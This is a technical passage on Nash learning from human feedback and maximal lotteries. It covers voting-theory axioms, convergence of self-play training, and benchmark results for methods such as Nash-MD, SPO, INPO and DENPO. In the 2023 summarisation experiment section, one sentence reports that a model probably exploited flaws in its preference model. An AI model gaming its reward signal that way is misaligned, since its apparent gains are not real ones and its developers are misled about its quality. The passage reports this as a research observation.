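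A response can therefore lose probability by becoming more popular. If half of type 1 in the earlier population with shares of 30%, 35% and 35% came to prefer y₁ to y₃, the margin of y₁ over y₃ would rise from 0.35 to 0.50 and the other margins would stay the same. The probability of y₁ would fall from 35% to 30%, while that of y₂ would rise from 35% to 43%. In *An Optimal Single-Winner Preferential Voting System Based on Game Theory* (2010), Rivest and Shen acknowledge this weakness in a voting system they built on the same game.

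### Equilibrium shares are not votes

In the three-type example, the equilibrium probabilities are the same numbers as the sizes of the types, but a response's probability doesn't always match the size of the type that favours it. Type 1 makes up 30% of the population, and its favoured response, y₂, gets 35%. Type 3 makes up 35%, and its favoured response, y₃, gets 30%.

The mismatch grows as the types become less equal in size. With ε = −1/3, type 1 makes up two-thirds of the population and the other types a sixth each. The equilibrium policy gives y₃ two-thirds of the time, although type 1 has no preference between y₃ and either alternative. It gives y₂, the only response that type 1 favours, a sixth of the time. This happens because the probability of y₃ in the formula depends on the margin between y₂ and y₁, which type 1's preference determines.

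The numbers match the sizes of the types only because each type has one firm preference, which makes the three margins add up to 1. They stop matching when people have complete rankings. Suppose 40% of a population share Ana's ranking (red, blue, green), 25% share Bob's (green, red, blue) and 35% share Carla's (blue, green, red). Red then beats blue by 0.30, blue beats green by 0.50, and green beats red by 0.20.

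| | First choice of | Equilibrium probability |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 40% | 50% |
| Blue | 35% | 20% |
| Green | 25% | 30% |

Blue has more first-choice supporters than green but gets a lower probability.

### The argument from expressiveness

Munos and colleagues give three reasons to prefer the game to a reward model. One is that a preference model can represent any pattern in the comparisons, including cycles. For the five people choosing a colour, it could learn all three shares exactly, though no set of scores can match them all. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) weighs this flexibility against a harder optimisation problem, since developers must find an equilibrium instead of maximising a fixed score.

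The game's flexibility matters only to the extent that scores can't express people's preferences. Koriyama and Liang study a version with a KL penalty, where the payoff can be any measure of how strongly people prefer one response to another. If that measure equals the difference between the two responses' scores, the game has the same solution as RLHF, and if it nearly equals that difference, the two solutions are close.

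NLHF uses the win rate itself as the payoff, so it can disagree with RLHF even when the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly. Munos and colleagues give an example in which three responses have scores of 0, log 9 ≈ 2.20 and log 2 ≈ 0.69. One policy gives the lowest-scoring response two-thirds of the time and the highest-scoring one a third of the time, for an average score of 0.73. Another always gives the middle response and scores 0.69. RLHF prefers the first policy for its higher average score, but NLHF prefers the second because it wins 50.5% of comparisons against the first. An occasional excellent answer counts for more in RLHF because scores have no upper limit, while a win rate cannot exceed 100%. If developers could choose any policy, both methods would pick one that always gives the highest-scoring response. The difference appears when something restricts the choice, as a KL penalty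 does.

Policies can also form a cycle when everyone ranks the responses in the same order. Suppose there are nine responses, numbered from 1 (worst) to 9 (best). The first policy chooses among 2, 4 and 9 with equal probability, the second among 1, 6 and 8, and the third among 3, 5 and 7. The first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each with a win rate of 5/9. This shows that policies cannot always be put in order by their win rates, but it is a weak argument against scores, because a reward maximiser would always give response 9, which no policy can beat.

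### The argument from diversity

Munos and colleagues also argue that a nearly equal mixture suits the three types better than a single response does, and that the mixture changes smoothly as the types change in size. But the equilibrium mixes responses because preferences form a cycle, not just because they differ. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that the equilibrium has to mix when no response has majority support against each of the others. When one response beats every other, the equilibrium always gives that response, even if a large minority dislikes it.

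The smoothness can also fail when a cycle breaks. Suppose 49% of people share Ana's ranking, 25% share Bob's and 26% share Carla's. The equilibrium answers red 50% of the time, green 48% and blue 2%. If Ana's group grows to 51% and the others shrink to 24% and 25%, red becomes the Condorcet winner and the equilibrium always answers red, so a shift of two percentage points takes green from 48% to zero. The reward maximiser is stable here, because red has the highest Borda score in both populations. Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) also find in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* that small changes in the make-up of a population can move the equilibrium sharply. A KL penalty softens these jumps, as it does for RLHF.

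A policy that varies its answers can still give a person an unsuitable one, because it chooses at random without knowing who is asking. In the population with shares of 30%, 35% and 35%, a person of type 1 gets y₁ as often as y₂, despite always preferring y₂. The mixture does, however, prevent any single response from excluding all the others.

### The argument about sampled responses

Developers usually use a policy to generate the responses for comparison. Munos and colleagues prove that the fitted scores depend on this policy whenever the Bradley–Terry model doesn't fit the preferences exactly. The scores are fitted to match each response's average win rate against the policy's responses, so changing how often the policy generates each response can change the ranking.

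The five people choosing a colour show the effect. When the policy generates the three colours equally often, red gets the highest score. If it instead generates green 10% of the time, and red and blue 45% each, red's average win rate against the sampled colours is 0.45 × 0.5 + 0.45 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 1 = 50.5%, and blue's is 0.45 × 0.6 + 0.45 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 55.5%. Blue now gets the highest score, although nobody's preferences have changed. With enough data, a preference model learns the same three shares in both cases, and the equilibrium policy always answers blue.

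A preference model is useful when developers train in several rounds, because they can keep it and add new comparisons to it. They have to refit a reward model after each round, since the policy then generates different responses.

The argument assumes plentiful data and a model flexible enough to fit it. If the policy generates green only 1% of the time, about 10 in every 1,000 sampled pairs compare green with red, so the estimate for that pair will be poor. This problem is one of the reasons Munos and colleagues use the KL penalty, which keeps the policy near responses that the data covers. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) points out that most analyses of these games assume the payoffs are known. Its method looks for rival policies that expose poorly covered comparisons and collects more data on their responses.

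Even with perfect data, the equilibrium depends on which responses are available. If Ana, Bob and Carla can choose only between red and blue, the equilibrium policy always answers red, which two of them prefer. Adding green creates the cycle and raises blue's probability from zero to 1/3. *Distortion in Online Voting* (2026) uses three voters with the same pattern of majorities to prove that adding an option can make an existing one more likely. The preference model is therefore less sensitive to the sampled responses than the policy that developers train on it. With a KL penalty, the reference policy determines which responses are available, because the equilibrium policy can give only responses that the reference policy could give.

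### The players are policies, not people

Both players in this game are policies, and they use the same payoff table. People's judgments fill in the table, but the three types are not players, so the equilibrium is not a settlement between them. Rivest and Shen explain their voting system in the same way. They imagine two voting systems that each pick a winner from the same ballots, and each system scores a point for every voter who prefers its choice.

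The population preference doesn't show whether there are groups. If there were none and everyone chose with the population's average probabilities, the payoff table and the equilibrium would be the same, so the equilibrium is not necessarily a settlement between groups.

In a bargain, each group has its own measure of how good an outcome is and can refuse an agreement that leaves it worse off than having none. NLHF gives groups neither a separate measure nor the right to refuse. Cai and colleagues accordingly list NLHF among methods for a general preference, separately from methods for balancing groups with conflicting values. Those balancing methods include welfare and bargaining objectives, and games in which the players are the people or groups giving feedback, who may misreport their preferences to influence the model.

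The equilibrium in NLHF doesn't protect against such misreporting, because it only rules out gains from changing a policy. In the earlier population, 40% of people share Ana's ranking and the equilibrium answers red 50% of the time, blue 20% and green 30%. If Ana's group claimed to prefer blue to red, blue would beat both other colours with 75% of the vote, so the policy would always answer blue. If the group values red at 1 and green at 0, it gains from the lie whenever it values blue above 0.625.

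## Maximal lotteries: the voting rule that the game computes

The equilibrium policy in NLHF follows a voting rule that Kreweras described in 1965 and Peter Fishburn studied in more detail in 1984. The rule selects a lottery, meaning a probability distribution over the options, and the winner is drawn from it at random. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, 2015) lists economists, mathematicians, political scientists and computer scientists who later rediscovered the rule, including Rivest and Shen.

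### The lottery that no other lottery beats

Write M(x, y) for the majority margin of option x over option y. These margins form a matrix with zeros on the diagonal, and M(y, x) = −M(x, y). If one option is drawn from a lottery p and another from a lottery q, the expected margin of p over q is

M(p, q) = Σ over all x and y of p(x) · M(x, y) · q(y)

The lottery p is a maximal lottery if M(p, q) ≥ 0 for every lottery q. We only need to check the lotteries q that always choose a single option, because the margin against any other lottery is a weighted average of the margins against these.

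For a fixed prompt, a policy is a lottery over responses. The population preference for x over y equals 1/2 + M(x, y)/2, so the win rate of π over π′ equals 1/2 + M(π, π′)/2. A policy therefore wins at least half the time against every rival exactly when it is a maximal lottery. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove this for the game without a KL penalty. Their result also covers people who are indifferent between two responses, provided those people choose at random. It may fail if they tend to click whichever response comes first, so developers should randomise the order.

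A linear program can find the lottery by choosing probabilities p(x) that add up to 1, and the largest number v such that the margin of p over every single option is at least v. The largest v is always zero, since a rival can copy p.

Brandl and Brandt (2017), in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, give an example with four budget proposals and 100 delegates. Of these, 25 rank the proposals ABCD, 20 rank them BACD, 45 rank them CADB and 10 rank them DBCA. The margins of the row over the column are:

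| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.8 |
| B | −0.4 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| C | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| D | −0.8 | 0.1 | −0.8 | 0 |

Each column gives one condition on the probabilities:

Against A: 0.1 p_C ≥ 0.4 p_B + 0.8 p_D

Against B: 0.4 p_A + 0.1 p_D ≥ 0.1 p_C

Against C: 0.1 p_B ≥ 0.1 p_A + 0.8 p_D

Against D: 0.8 p_A + 0.8 p_C ≥ 0.1 p_B

The conditions against A and C together require p_C to be at least 4p_A + 40p_D, while the condition against B requires it to be at most 4p_A + p_D. Both can hold only if p_D is zero. Then p_A and p_B are equal and p_C is four times as large as each, so the lottery is A 1/6, B 1/6 and C 2/3. The lottery never picks D, although a majority prefers D to B.

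A language model has far too many possible responses for a linear program, so developers have to approach the lottery through training.

### The von Neumann winner

Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues arrived at the same solution in *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2015) while working on search engines and recommender systems. In a dueling-bandits problem, a learner repeatedly picks two options and observes only which one wins. A search engine can do this by mixing the results of two ranking methods and recording which method's results the user prefers. Most earlier work had assumed that some option beats all the others. Dudík and colleagues replaced this option with a "von Neumann winner", a random choice that wins at least half its duels against every option.

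They then extended the idea to policies, which choose an option according to the context, such as the user's query. They treated each policy as one option in an enormous matrix, where each entry is the average result of a duel between two policies. NLHF defined its game between language models the same way eight years later.

The von Neumann winner can exclude an option that looks strong by other measures. In one example, the fourth of five options beats three of the others and has the highest Borda score, but the lottery gives it zero probability and gives each of the first three a one-third chance. The fourth option beats two of those three by 60 to 40 but loses to the other by 75 to 25, so it wins only 48.3% of its duels against the lottery.

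### Three guarantees

Voting theorists judge rules by axioms, conditions that a rule should meet for every possible population. Maximal lotteries meet three axioms that matter for a chatbot.

**Condorcet consistency** requires the rule to elect a Condorcet winner whenever there is one. Maximal lotteries do this because any lottery that sometimes picks another option has a negative margin against the Condorcet winner. So for the five people choosing a colour, the lottery always picks blue.

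A single response may not beat every other possible response, so Maura-Rivero and colleagues use the Smith set, the smallest group of responses in which every member beats every response outside the group. A request to summarise the French Revolution might have many good summaries in its Smith set and no single winner. A maximal lottery picks only responses from the Smith set, because a lottery that sometimes picked others would lose to the same lottery restricted to the set. However, the Smith set can be large, and then this guarantee rules out very little.

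**Invariance to exact clones** means that adding a clone of one response doesn't change the probabilities of the others, so a chatbot's answers don't depend on how many ways there are to phrase each one. Suppose Ana, Bob and Carla, whose preferences form a cycle, can also answer "emerald", which each of them ranks next to green. Red and blue keep their probabilities of 1/3, and green and emerald share the remaining third. If two of the three people prefer green to emerald, green gets that whole third.

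Taking a majority vote on each pair before fitting a reward model doesn't give this protection. With three colours, each wins one contest. If developers add an exact copy of red, green beats both copies and comes first with two wins.

**Population consistency** means that if the same lottery is maximal in two separate populations, it is also maximal when they are merged. Developers who survey two countries and get the same policy from both can therefore pool the data and keep that policy, whatever the countries' sizes. This works because the merged margins are weighted averages of the two countries' margins. If the lottery's margin against a rival is at least zero in both countries, the average is too. The axiom does not cover cases where the two countries' lotteries differ.

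These guarantees apply to the game without a KL penalty. With a penalty, even a Condorcet winner gets a probability below 1. Splitting a response into two copies still changes nothing if the copies divide its reference probability between them. But an answer that the reference policy gives more often, perhaps because there are many ways to phrase it, has an advantage.

### Why the rule needs chance

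Other voting rules have some of these properties, but only maximal lotteries have all three. Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, compared nine methods for ranking AI systems, treating each test as a voter. Borda, plurality and approval voting have population consistency but not the other two. Ranked pairs and the Schulze method have Condorcet consistency and clone invariance but not population consistency.

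Brandl and colleagues proved that maximal lotteries are the only rule that meets all three axioms, not just among those nine but among all rules that treat everyone equally and depend only on the share of people who hold each ranking. The theorem also makes some technical assumptions, for example that ties are rare and that a small change in the population cannot introduce a very different lottery. It requires a pool of at least four possible options.

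The result depends on allowing lotteries, because under the same assumptions no deterministic rule is both clone-invariant and population-consistent. Picking a person at random and giving that person's favourite meets both conditions, but it isn't Condorcet-consistent. With the five people, it would answer red 40% of the time.

The size of each margin matters too. Kreweras's original version recorded only which option won each contest, and this breaks population consistency. Suppose that in one country red beats blue by 0.5, blue beats green by 0.1 and green beats red by 0.1. In another country of equal size the cycle is reversed, with blue beating red by 0.1, green beating blue by 0.3 and red beating green by 0.3. Kreweras's version gives each colour a one-third chance in both countries. But when the populations are merged, red beats both other colours, so the rule always picks red. Developers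 who keep only the majority's choice on each pair would be playing Kreweras's version of the game.

### What happens to Arrow's theorem

By Arrow's theorem, only a dictatorship can produce a collective ranking that respects unanimous preferences and satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives. Brandl and Brandt keep both conditions but apply them to lotteries, and they allow the collective preference to contain cycles. A collective preference with cycles can still have a best lottery, by the minimax theorem. They also require the rule to treat everyone equally, which is stronger than ruling out a dictator. They proved that, with five or more options, only one rule meets these conditions. It compares two lotteries by their expected majority margin, and the best lottery under this comparison is the maximal lottery.

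The result depends on the strong assumption that each person prefers whichever of two lotteries is more likely to give the better outcome. Someone who ranks A above B and B above C must therefore prefer a two-thirds chance of A and a one-third chance of C to a guaranteed B, even if B is nearly as good as A and C is a disaster. Brandl and Brandt cite experiments in which people chose between lotteries in this way, but many people would surely take B when C is bad enough.

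Brandl and Brandt show that, with four or more options and a sufficiently varied set of possible preferences, no rule can meet the conditions without this assumption. In particular, no rule can meet them if people weigh how good each outcome is, as in standard expected utility theory, unless each person sorts the options into only two levels, such as good and bad.

Independence also applies only to comparisons between lotteries, not to the probabilities in the winning lottery. Adding green to Ana, Bob and Carla's options still raises blue's probability from zero to 1/3, although the collective preference for red over blue hasn't changed. The rule does guarantee that removing an option with zero probability leaves the lottery maximal. In the budget example, the delegates could withdraw proposal D without affecting the result. Borda scores have no such guarantee, which is why removing green,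 the lowest-scoring colour, changed the winner for the five people.

### Training a model on three populations

Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested whether training produces these lotteries in practice. They used the same comparisons to train the small Gemma model with RLHF and with Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO), a method that approaches the equilibrium of the game. SPO samples several answers from the model and rewards each one according to the population's average preference for it over the others.

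| Population | RLHF | SPO | Maximal lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five people, three colours | Red almost always | Blue almost always | Always blue |
| Five people, red and blue only | Blue almost always | Blue almost always | Always blue |
| Three people in a cycle | Always green | Each colour about 33% | Each colour 1/3 |

SPO matched the maximal lottery in all three cases, so adding green didn't change its answer for the five people.

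Differences in the training settings could have affected the results. SPO ran for 30 passes through the data and RLHF for four, and RLHF used a higher learning rate. The RLHF model learned from a fitted reward model, while SPO used preference shares counted directly from the data, which avoided errors from fitting a preference model. The researchers also filled 10% of each SPO batch with colours drawn equally often and added a reward for varied answers.

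These settings don't explain the results for the five people, since a push towards variety would make it harder to settle on blue. They matter more for the cycle, because the maximal lottery there gives the three colours equal probability, and so would a model that only followed the push towards variety. A cycle with unequal margins would be a better test. If its maximal lottery were 50%, 20% and 30%, for example, the model's probabilities would show whether it had learned the margins.

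The experiments therefore support the theory in a case with three one-word answers and known preferences. They don't test long answers, where developers have to estimate preferences from a small sample of the possible comparisons.

### When a random answer is acceptable

With a maximal lottery, two people who ask the same question may get different answers purely by chance. Language models already vary their wording, but a maximal lottery can also vary the substance.

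Brandl and colleagues discuss when people would accept a lottery in elections and group decisions. They expect many people to see a lottery for the US presidency as a failure of democracy. A small group that often votes on where to hold its next meeting would probably accept one, because the results even out over time. A chatbot answers common questions many times a day, so its answers even out across users, although a person who asks only once gets a single draw.

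The lottery usually gives positive probability to only a few options. Dudík and colleagues used simulated users to compute von Neumann winners for more than a million sets of search-ranking methods. No winner included more than five methods, and the vast majority included one or three. Lotteries over text may include more options, since a model can express the same answer in many ways.

Randomising is easiest to defend for matters of taste, such as a favourite colour or a name for a cat. Any of the leading answers will do, and when majorities form a cycle there is no good reason to give everyone the same answer.

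Contested opinions are a harder case. If majorities form a cycle over three answers to a political question, a lottery stops one view from reaching every user. But each user sees only one answer and may take it for the chatbot's settled position. An answer that explains the main views avoids this problem, and the rule always selects it if a majority prefers it to each of the alternatives.

A maximal lottery is a poor way to settle facts, because votes don't make an answer true. Suppose majorities form a cycle over three incompatible answers about the maximum safe dose of a drug. At most one is right, so giving each one a third of the time misinforms at least two-thirds of users. Developers need better evidence about the dose, which no voting rule can supply.

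A maximal lottery can also give some probability to a dangerous response that wins enough comparisons, because the rule counts how often one response beats another and ignores how much harm each could do. Developers can exclude unacceptable responses first and let people's preferences decide among the rest, but they then need another way to decide what is unacceptable.

### Near-copies

The guarantee about clones holds only if everyone ranks the two responses next to each other. Real paraphrases will rarely meet that condition. Halpern and colleagues note that near-copies can change the lottery no matter how close they are to the original.

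In an example from Delemazure (2026), *Independence of Approximate Clones*, adding a paraphrase of one response changes which response the lottery gives. Suppose 2,001 people compare two responses, *b* and *c*, and 1,001 of them prefer *c*, so the lottery always gives *c*. Developers then add a paraphrase of *b*, called *a*. One thousand people rank the responses *a*, *b*, *c*, another thousand rank them *c*, *b*, *a*, and the last person ranks them *a*, *c*, *b*. All but one of the 2,001 people rank *a* next to *b*. Yet *a* beats both *b* and *c* by 1,001 votes to 1,000, so the lottery always gives *a*.

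Every rule that follows the majority when there are only two options is vulnerable to examples of this kind, so maximal lotteries are no worse than other majority rules in this respect. The example also depends on a very close vote. Without a near-tie, a small departure from exact cloning changes the lottery only slightly. Delemazure also looked at Scottish local elections, figure skating scores and people's rankings of statements written by a language model. The closer two candidates were to being clones, the less often removing one changed the result. Those tests used other voting rules, but they suggest that near-copies do less harm in practice than in the worst cases.

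### Strength of feeling

Like the population preference, majority margins don't measure how much people care. Brandl and Brandt's theorem shows that no rule that treats people equally can meet Arrow's conditions and also take account of how strongly each person feels. Better use of the same comparisons wouldn't fully solve the problem because, as Halpern and colleagues point out, two populations can produce identical preference shares even when the average benefit they get from each response is different.

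## Training a language model towards the equilibrium

Developers approach the equilibrium by sampling responses, comparing them using the preference model, and making the winners more likely. Whether this process converges depends on the opponent the model trains against.

### Why self-play goes round in circles

The simplest opponent is the model itself. Write π_t for the policy after t updates. The standard self-play update raises a response's probability according to its win rate against the current policy:

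π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) · e^(η · P(y ≻ π_t))

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and η (eta) is the step size.

Take the earlier population in which 40% share Ana's ranking, 25% share Bob's and 35% share Carla's, and the equilibrium answers red 50% of the time, blue 20% and green 30%. Suppose the model starts by giving the colours equally often and trains against itself with η = 10:

| Updates | Red | Blue | Green |
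|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 1 | 37% | 44% | 19% |
| 4 | 88% | 6% | 6% |
| 9 | 12% | 2% | 86% |
| 12 | 2% | 93% | 6% |

Blue does best against the starting policy, so its probability rises. Red beats blue, so red takes over next, followed by green and then blue again, with each swing wider than the last.

Smaller steps slow this down but don't cure it. In one update, the KL divergence of π_t from the equilibrium π* changes by

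log Σ π_t(y) · e^(η · P(y ≻ π_t)) − η · P(π* ≻ π_t)

The second term equals η/2, because an equilibrium that uses every response ties with every policy. The first term is at least η/2, because the average of an exponential is never less than the exponential of the average. The divergence therefore never falls. In the example, it rises from 0.069 to 0.128 after one update. The problem comes from mixed equilibria. If one response beats all the others, the second term is larger than η/2, and small enough steps bring the policy closer to the equilibrium.

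The average of all the policies approaches the equilibrium if the steps are small enough, but to use it, developers would have to keep every past version of the model and pick one at random to answer each prompt. A model with 9 billion parameters takes up about 18 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so a thousand versions would need about 18 terabytes. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (2025) therefore lists convergence of the last policy, not just the average, as a requirement for using NLHF with language models.

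### Nash-MD

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* solves this problem with the KL penalty. Munos and colleagues designed an algorithm, Nash-MD, whose last policy converges to the single equilibrium of the penalised game. MD stands for mirror descent, a family of methods that limit the size of each update.

Each update has two steps. The first forms an opponent from the current policy and the reference policy:

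π′_t(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1 − ητ) · π_ref(y)^(ητ)

This is a geometric mixture, which multiplies powers of the two probabilities instead of averaging them. The larger ητ is, the closer the opponent is to the reference policy. The second step applies the exponential update to the opponent, using win rates against it:

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π′_t(y) · e^(η · P(y ≻ π′_t))

Developers need to store only the current and reference policies. The repeated pull towards the reference policy counteracts the outward spiral.

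Munos and colleagues prove that each update satisfies

KL(π* ‖ π_{t+1}) ≤ (1 − η_t τ) · KL(π* ‖ π_t) + 2η_t²

where π* is now the equilibrium of the penalised game. The first term shrinks the old distance, and the second allows for overshooting. A constant step size would leave some overshoot forever, so they let it fall over time, with η_t = 2/(τ(t + 2)). After T updates,

KL(π* ‖ π_T) ≤ 8 / (τ²(T + 1))

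We can run the algorithm on the same three colours, with τ = 0.1 and a reference policy that gives each colour equally often. The penalised equilibrium is about 44% red, 32% blue and 24% green. This is closer to the reference policy than the equilibrium without the penalty, which is 50% red, 20% blue and 30% green.

For the first update, η = 10 and ητ = 1, so the opponent is the reference policy. Red wins 51.7% of comparisons against it, blue 53.3% and green 45%. The new policy is 37% red, 44% blue and 19% green, the same as after one round of self-play.

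For the second update, η = 6.67 and ητ = 2/3. The opponent is 35% red, 37% blue and 28% green. Against this opponent, red wins 52.7% of the time, blue 51.8% and green 44.3%. The new policy is 41% red, 40% blue and 19% green, whereas self-play with η = 10 has already reached 54% red and 8% green. After five updates, the Nash-MD policy is 45% red, 35% blue and 20% green.

At that point the divergence from the equilibrium is about 0.005, but the bound guarantees only that it is below 133. The bound would take about 80,000 updates to fall to 0.01. It is useful mainly because it shows that the last policy converges, and because it doesn't depend on the number of possible responses. Munos and colleagues contrast their method with a related one whose speed depends on the smallest probability in the reference policy, which is tiny for a language model. Halving τ brings the penalised equilibrium closer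 to the maximal lottery but makes the bound four times larger.

The version for neural networks, Nash-MD-PG, only approximates this algorithm. For each prompt, it samples one response from the current model and one from the opponent, then adjusts the model according to the predicted preference between them, minus the KL penalty. It takes a small step instead of solving for the best new policy, as the algorithm does. It builds the geometric mixture one word fragment at a time, and developers choose the reference policy's share of the mixture, β, by hand and keep it fixed. The convergence proof doesn't cover these changes.

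### The 2023 summarisation experiment

Munos and colleagues tested Nash-MD-PG on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts that models learn to summarise. They trained a preference model and a reward model, each with 3 billion parameters, on the same 92,820 human comparisons. On test data, the preference model agreed with people about 78% of the time, compared with about 76% for the reward model. They then trained a smaller model for 10,000 steps with each method. PaLM 2 Large, a Google language model, judged 2,000 comparisons for each pair of trained models.

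| Reference policy's share of the opponent (β) | Win rate against the RLHF model |
|---|---|
| 0 (self-play) | 48.9% |
| 0.125 | 59.8% |
| 0.25 | 51.9% |
| 0.375 | 56.1% |
| 0.5 | 50.1% |
| 0.625 | 43.6% |
| 0.75 | 28.4% |
| 1 (reference policy only) | 14.8% |

Training worked best when the opponent was mostly the current model, with some of the reference policy mixed in. The model trained only against the reference policy beat that policy 94% of the time but lost to every other trained model. Munos and colleagues suspect that it overfitted to its one opponent and exploited flaws in the preference model. They also tried an opponent whose parameters were a running average of past parameters, which takes less computation than averaging the policies. The best model trained this way won 51% of comparisons with the RLHF model.

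The sampling error on each figure is at most 2.3 percentage points. This doesn't include differences between training runs, and those differences may explain why β = 0.25 did worse than the values on either side.

The 59.8% result is limited evidence that either method is superior, and Munos and colleagues say they did not aim to show this. The two methods used different learned models, whose quality affects the outcome, and the researchers did not tune the settings thoroughly. RLHF also beat the starting model slightly more often than the best Nash-MD model did (99.0% against 98.2%).

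### Making self-play cheaper

Later methods mostly kept self-play and made it easier to run. Gokul Swamy and colleagues proposed SPO, the method used in the three-colour experiments, in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024). Training two rival models tends to be unstable. Because the two players have the same options and payoffs, SPO can instead train one model against its own samples. In tests where groups with different preferences created cycles, SPO found the equilibrium mixture, while training on a reward model always ended with a single answer.

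SPPO, from *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (2024), turns the exponential update into a regression problem. Developers sample several responses to each prompt and estimate each one's win rate against the others. They then train the model to change the logarithm of each response's probability by η × (win rate − ½). This avoids calculating a sum over every possible text to make the new probabilities add up to 1.

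The estimates can go wrong when two responses mean the same thing. *S-SPPO* (2026) found that a preference model may still rate one as clearly better, and that training on this meaningless difference then makes the policy worse. Its remedy weakens the training signal for such pairs. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) proves that the average policy still converges when the preference model itself changes during training, provided the preference model settles quickly enough.

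Direct Nash Optimization, which *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) studies empirically, trains the model on pairs of its own responses, using the same kind of loss as a Bradley–Terry fit. Iterative Nash Policy Optimization (INPO) needs no separate step to estimate win rates. Suppose developers sample two responses, y and y′, from the current policy π_t and collect one judgment. Since y′ is a random draw from the policy, y wins with probability P(y ≻ π_t), so the judgment is a noisy but unbiased estimate of the win rate that the update needs. INPO starts each update from the same geometric mixture as Nash-MD, but uses win rates against the current policy.

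### Getting the last policy to converge

According to Cai and colleagues, the proofs for SPO, SPPO and Direct Nash Optimization guarantee that the average of the policies converges to the equilibrium. INPO's proof guarantees that the last policy converges, so developers can use the final model directly.

Several newer methods reach the last-policy guarantee in other ways. Magnetic preference optimisation keeps a KL penalty but replaces the reference policy with the current policy from time to time, so the penalty stops holding the model near its starting point. Extragradient methods take a trial step, measure each response's win rate against the trial policy, and use those win rates to update the original policy. In the three-colour example without a penalty, an ordinary self-play step with η = 5 increases the divergence from the equilibrium from 0.069 to 0.085. An extragradient step of the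 same size reduces it to 0.058, because the win rates measured after the trial step already include red's wins against the extra blue.

Mirror prox is an extragradient method that measures the size of its steps with a quantity such as the KL divergence. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) analyses a closely related method, in which each update uses win rates against the policy that the update will produce rather than the current policy. Each update then shrinks the distance to the equilibrium by a constant factor, apart from an error that comes from solving for the new policy only approximately.

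Optimistic methods avoid the second check by reusing earlier win rates. *Unregularized Linear Convergence* proves that one of them converges quickly without any KL penalty if some equilibrium gives every response a positive probability. This condition is hard to meet for a language model, because most possible texts are gibberish that would have zero probability in any equilibrium. Koriyama and Liang prove that the last policy converges under mirror descent in the penalised game. The guaranteed rate is faster when the payoffs are closer to differences between scores, which is also when the game adds less to RLHF.

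### Training against several earlier versions

A model that trains against one opponent can overfit to it and swing back and forth. *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses several opponents at once. In the main version of the method, MNPO, these are earlier versions of the model, each with a weight. Training still produces one policy that gives one answer at a time, unlike the multi-player game described in a later section, which produces several answers.

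Wu and colleagues presented the method at ICLR 2026. They fine-tuned Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, in three rounds, using a reward model, ArmoRM, to supply the preferences and GPT-5-mini to judge the results. One baseline was direct preference optimization (DPO), a widely used method that assumes the Bradley–Terry model but fits the policy to the comparisons without a separate reward model.

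| | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.2% | 45.0% | 6.49 |
| DPO | 54.4% | 45.6% | 6.87 |
| SPPO | 56.0% | 43.9% | 6.86 |
| INPO | 56.1% | 48.0% | 6.95 |
| MNPO | 57.3% | 52.3% | 7.03 |

In AlpacaEval, an AI judge compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with a fixed set of answers. The figures here correct for the judge's preference for longer answers. Arena-Hard compares a model's answers to 500 difficult prompts with a fixed opponent's answers, and MT-Bench scores 80 short conversations.

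MNPO came first on all three benchmarks, but some of the gaps are small. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so a win rate near 57% has a standard error of roughly 1.7 percentage points, and MNPO's 1.2-point lead over INPO is weak evidence that it is better. The four-point lead on Arena-Hard is more substantial. Wu and colleagues also highlight that MNPO was the only method to score above zero on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, but its score of 3.33% amounts to one correct answer out of 30.

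In a second version, each player follows a different reward model, which comes closer to representing people with different values. The players then don't share one payoff table, so the convergence proof no longer applies. The three models in this version scored between 56.0% and 59.6% on AlpacaEval.

### Finding responses the model rarely gives

Self-play learns only from responses that the model already produces, which can make learning very slow. In *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, Tianlong Nan and colleagues construct a case in which the number of comparisons INPO needs grows exponentially as the KL penalty gets weaker. With the penalty of 0.0025 that they use in their experiments, their formula gives more than 10⁴⁰ comparisons. INPO still improved the model considerably in those experiments, so the worst case is far from typical.

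Their practical method, DENPO, combines the search for poorly covered comparisons with a term that keeps each update stable. They tested it on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, with 20,000 prompts in each of three rounds. A reward model again supplied the preferences. They repeated each training run three times, so we can see how much the results vary:

| | AlpacaEval, judged by GPT-4o mini | AlpacaEval, judged by GPT-4 Turbo | Arena-Hard |
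|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.8% | 28.6% | 36.4% |
| INPO, default step size | 53.7% ± 0.4 | 45.8% ± 0.5 | 50.8% ± 1.9 |
| INPO, largest step size | 30.2% ± 2.4 | 26.8% ± 1.6 | 17.7% ± 5.4 |
| DENPO, largest step size | 58.3% ± 1.0 | 47.9% ± 1.5 | 55.1% ± 2.2 |

DENPO's clearest advantage is stability. With the largest steps, INPO ended up worse than the starting model, while DENPO did well. DENPO scored two to five points higher than INPO did with its default setting, but it did no better than INPO when both used that setting.

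### Computing the equilibrium when the model answers

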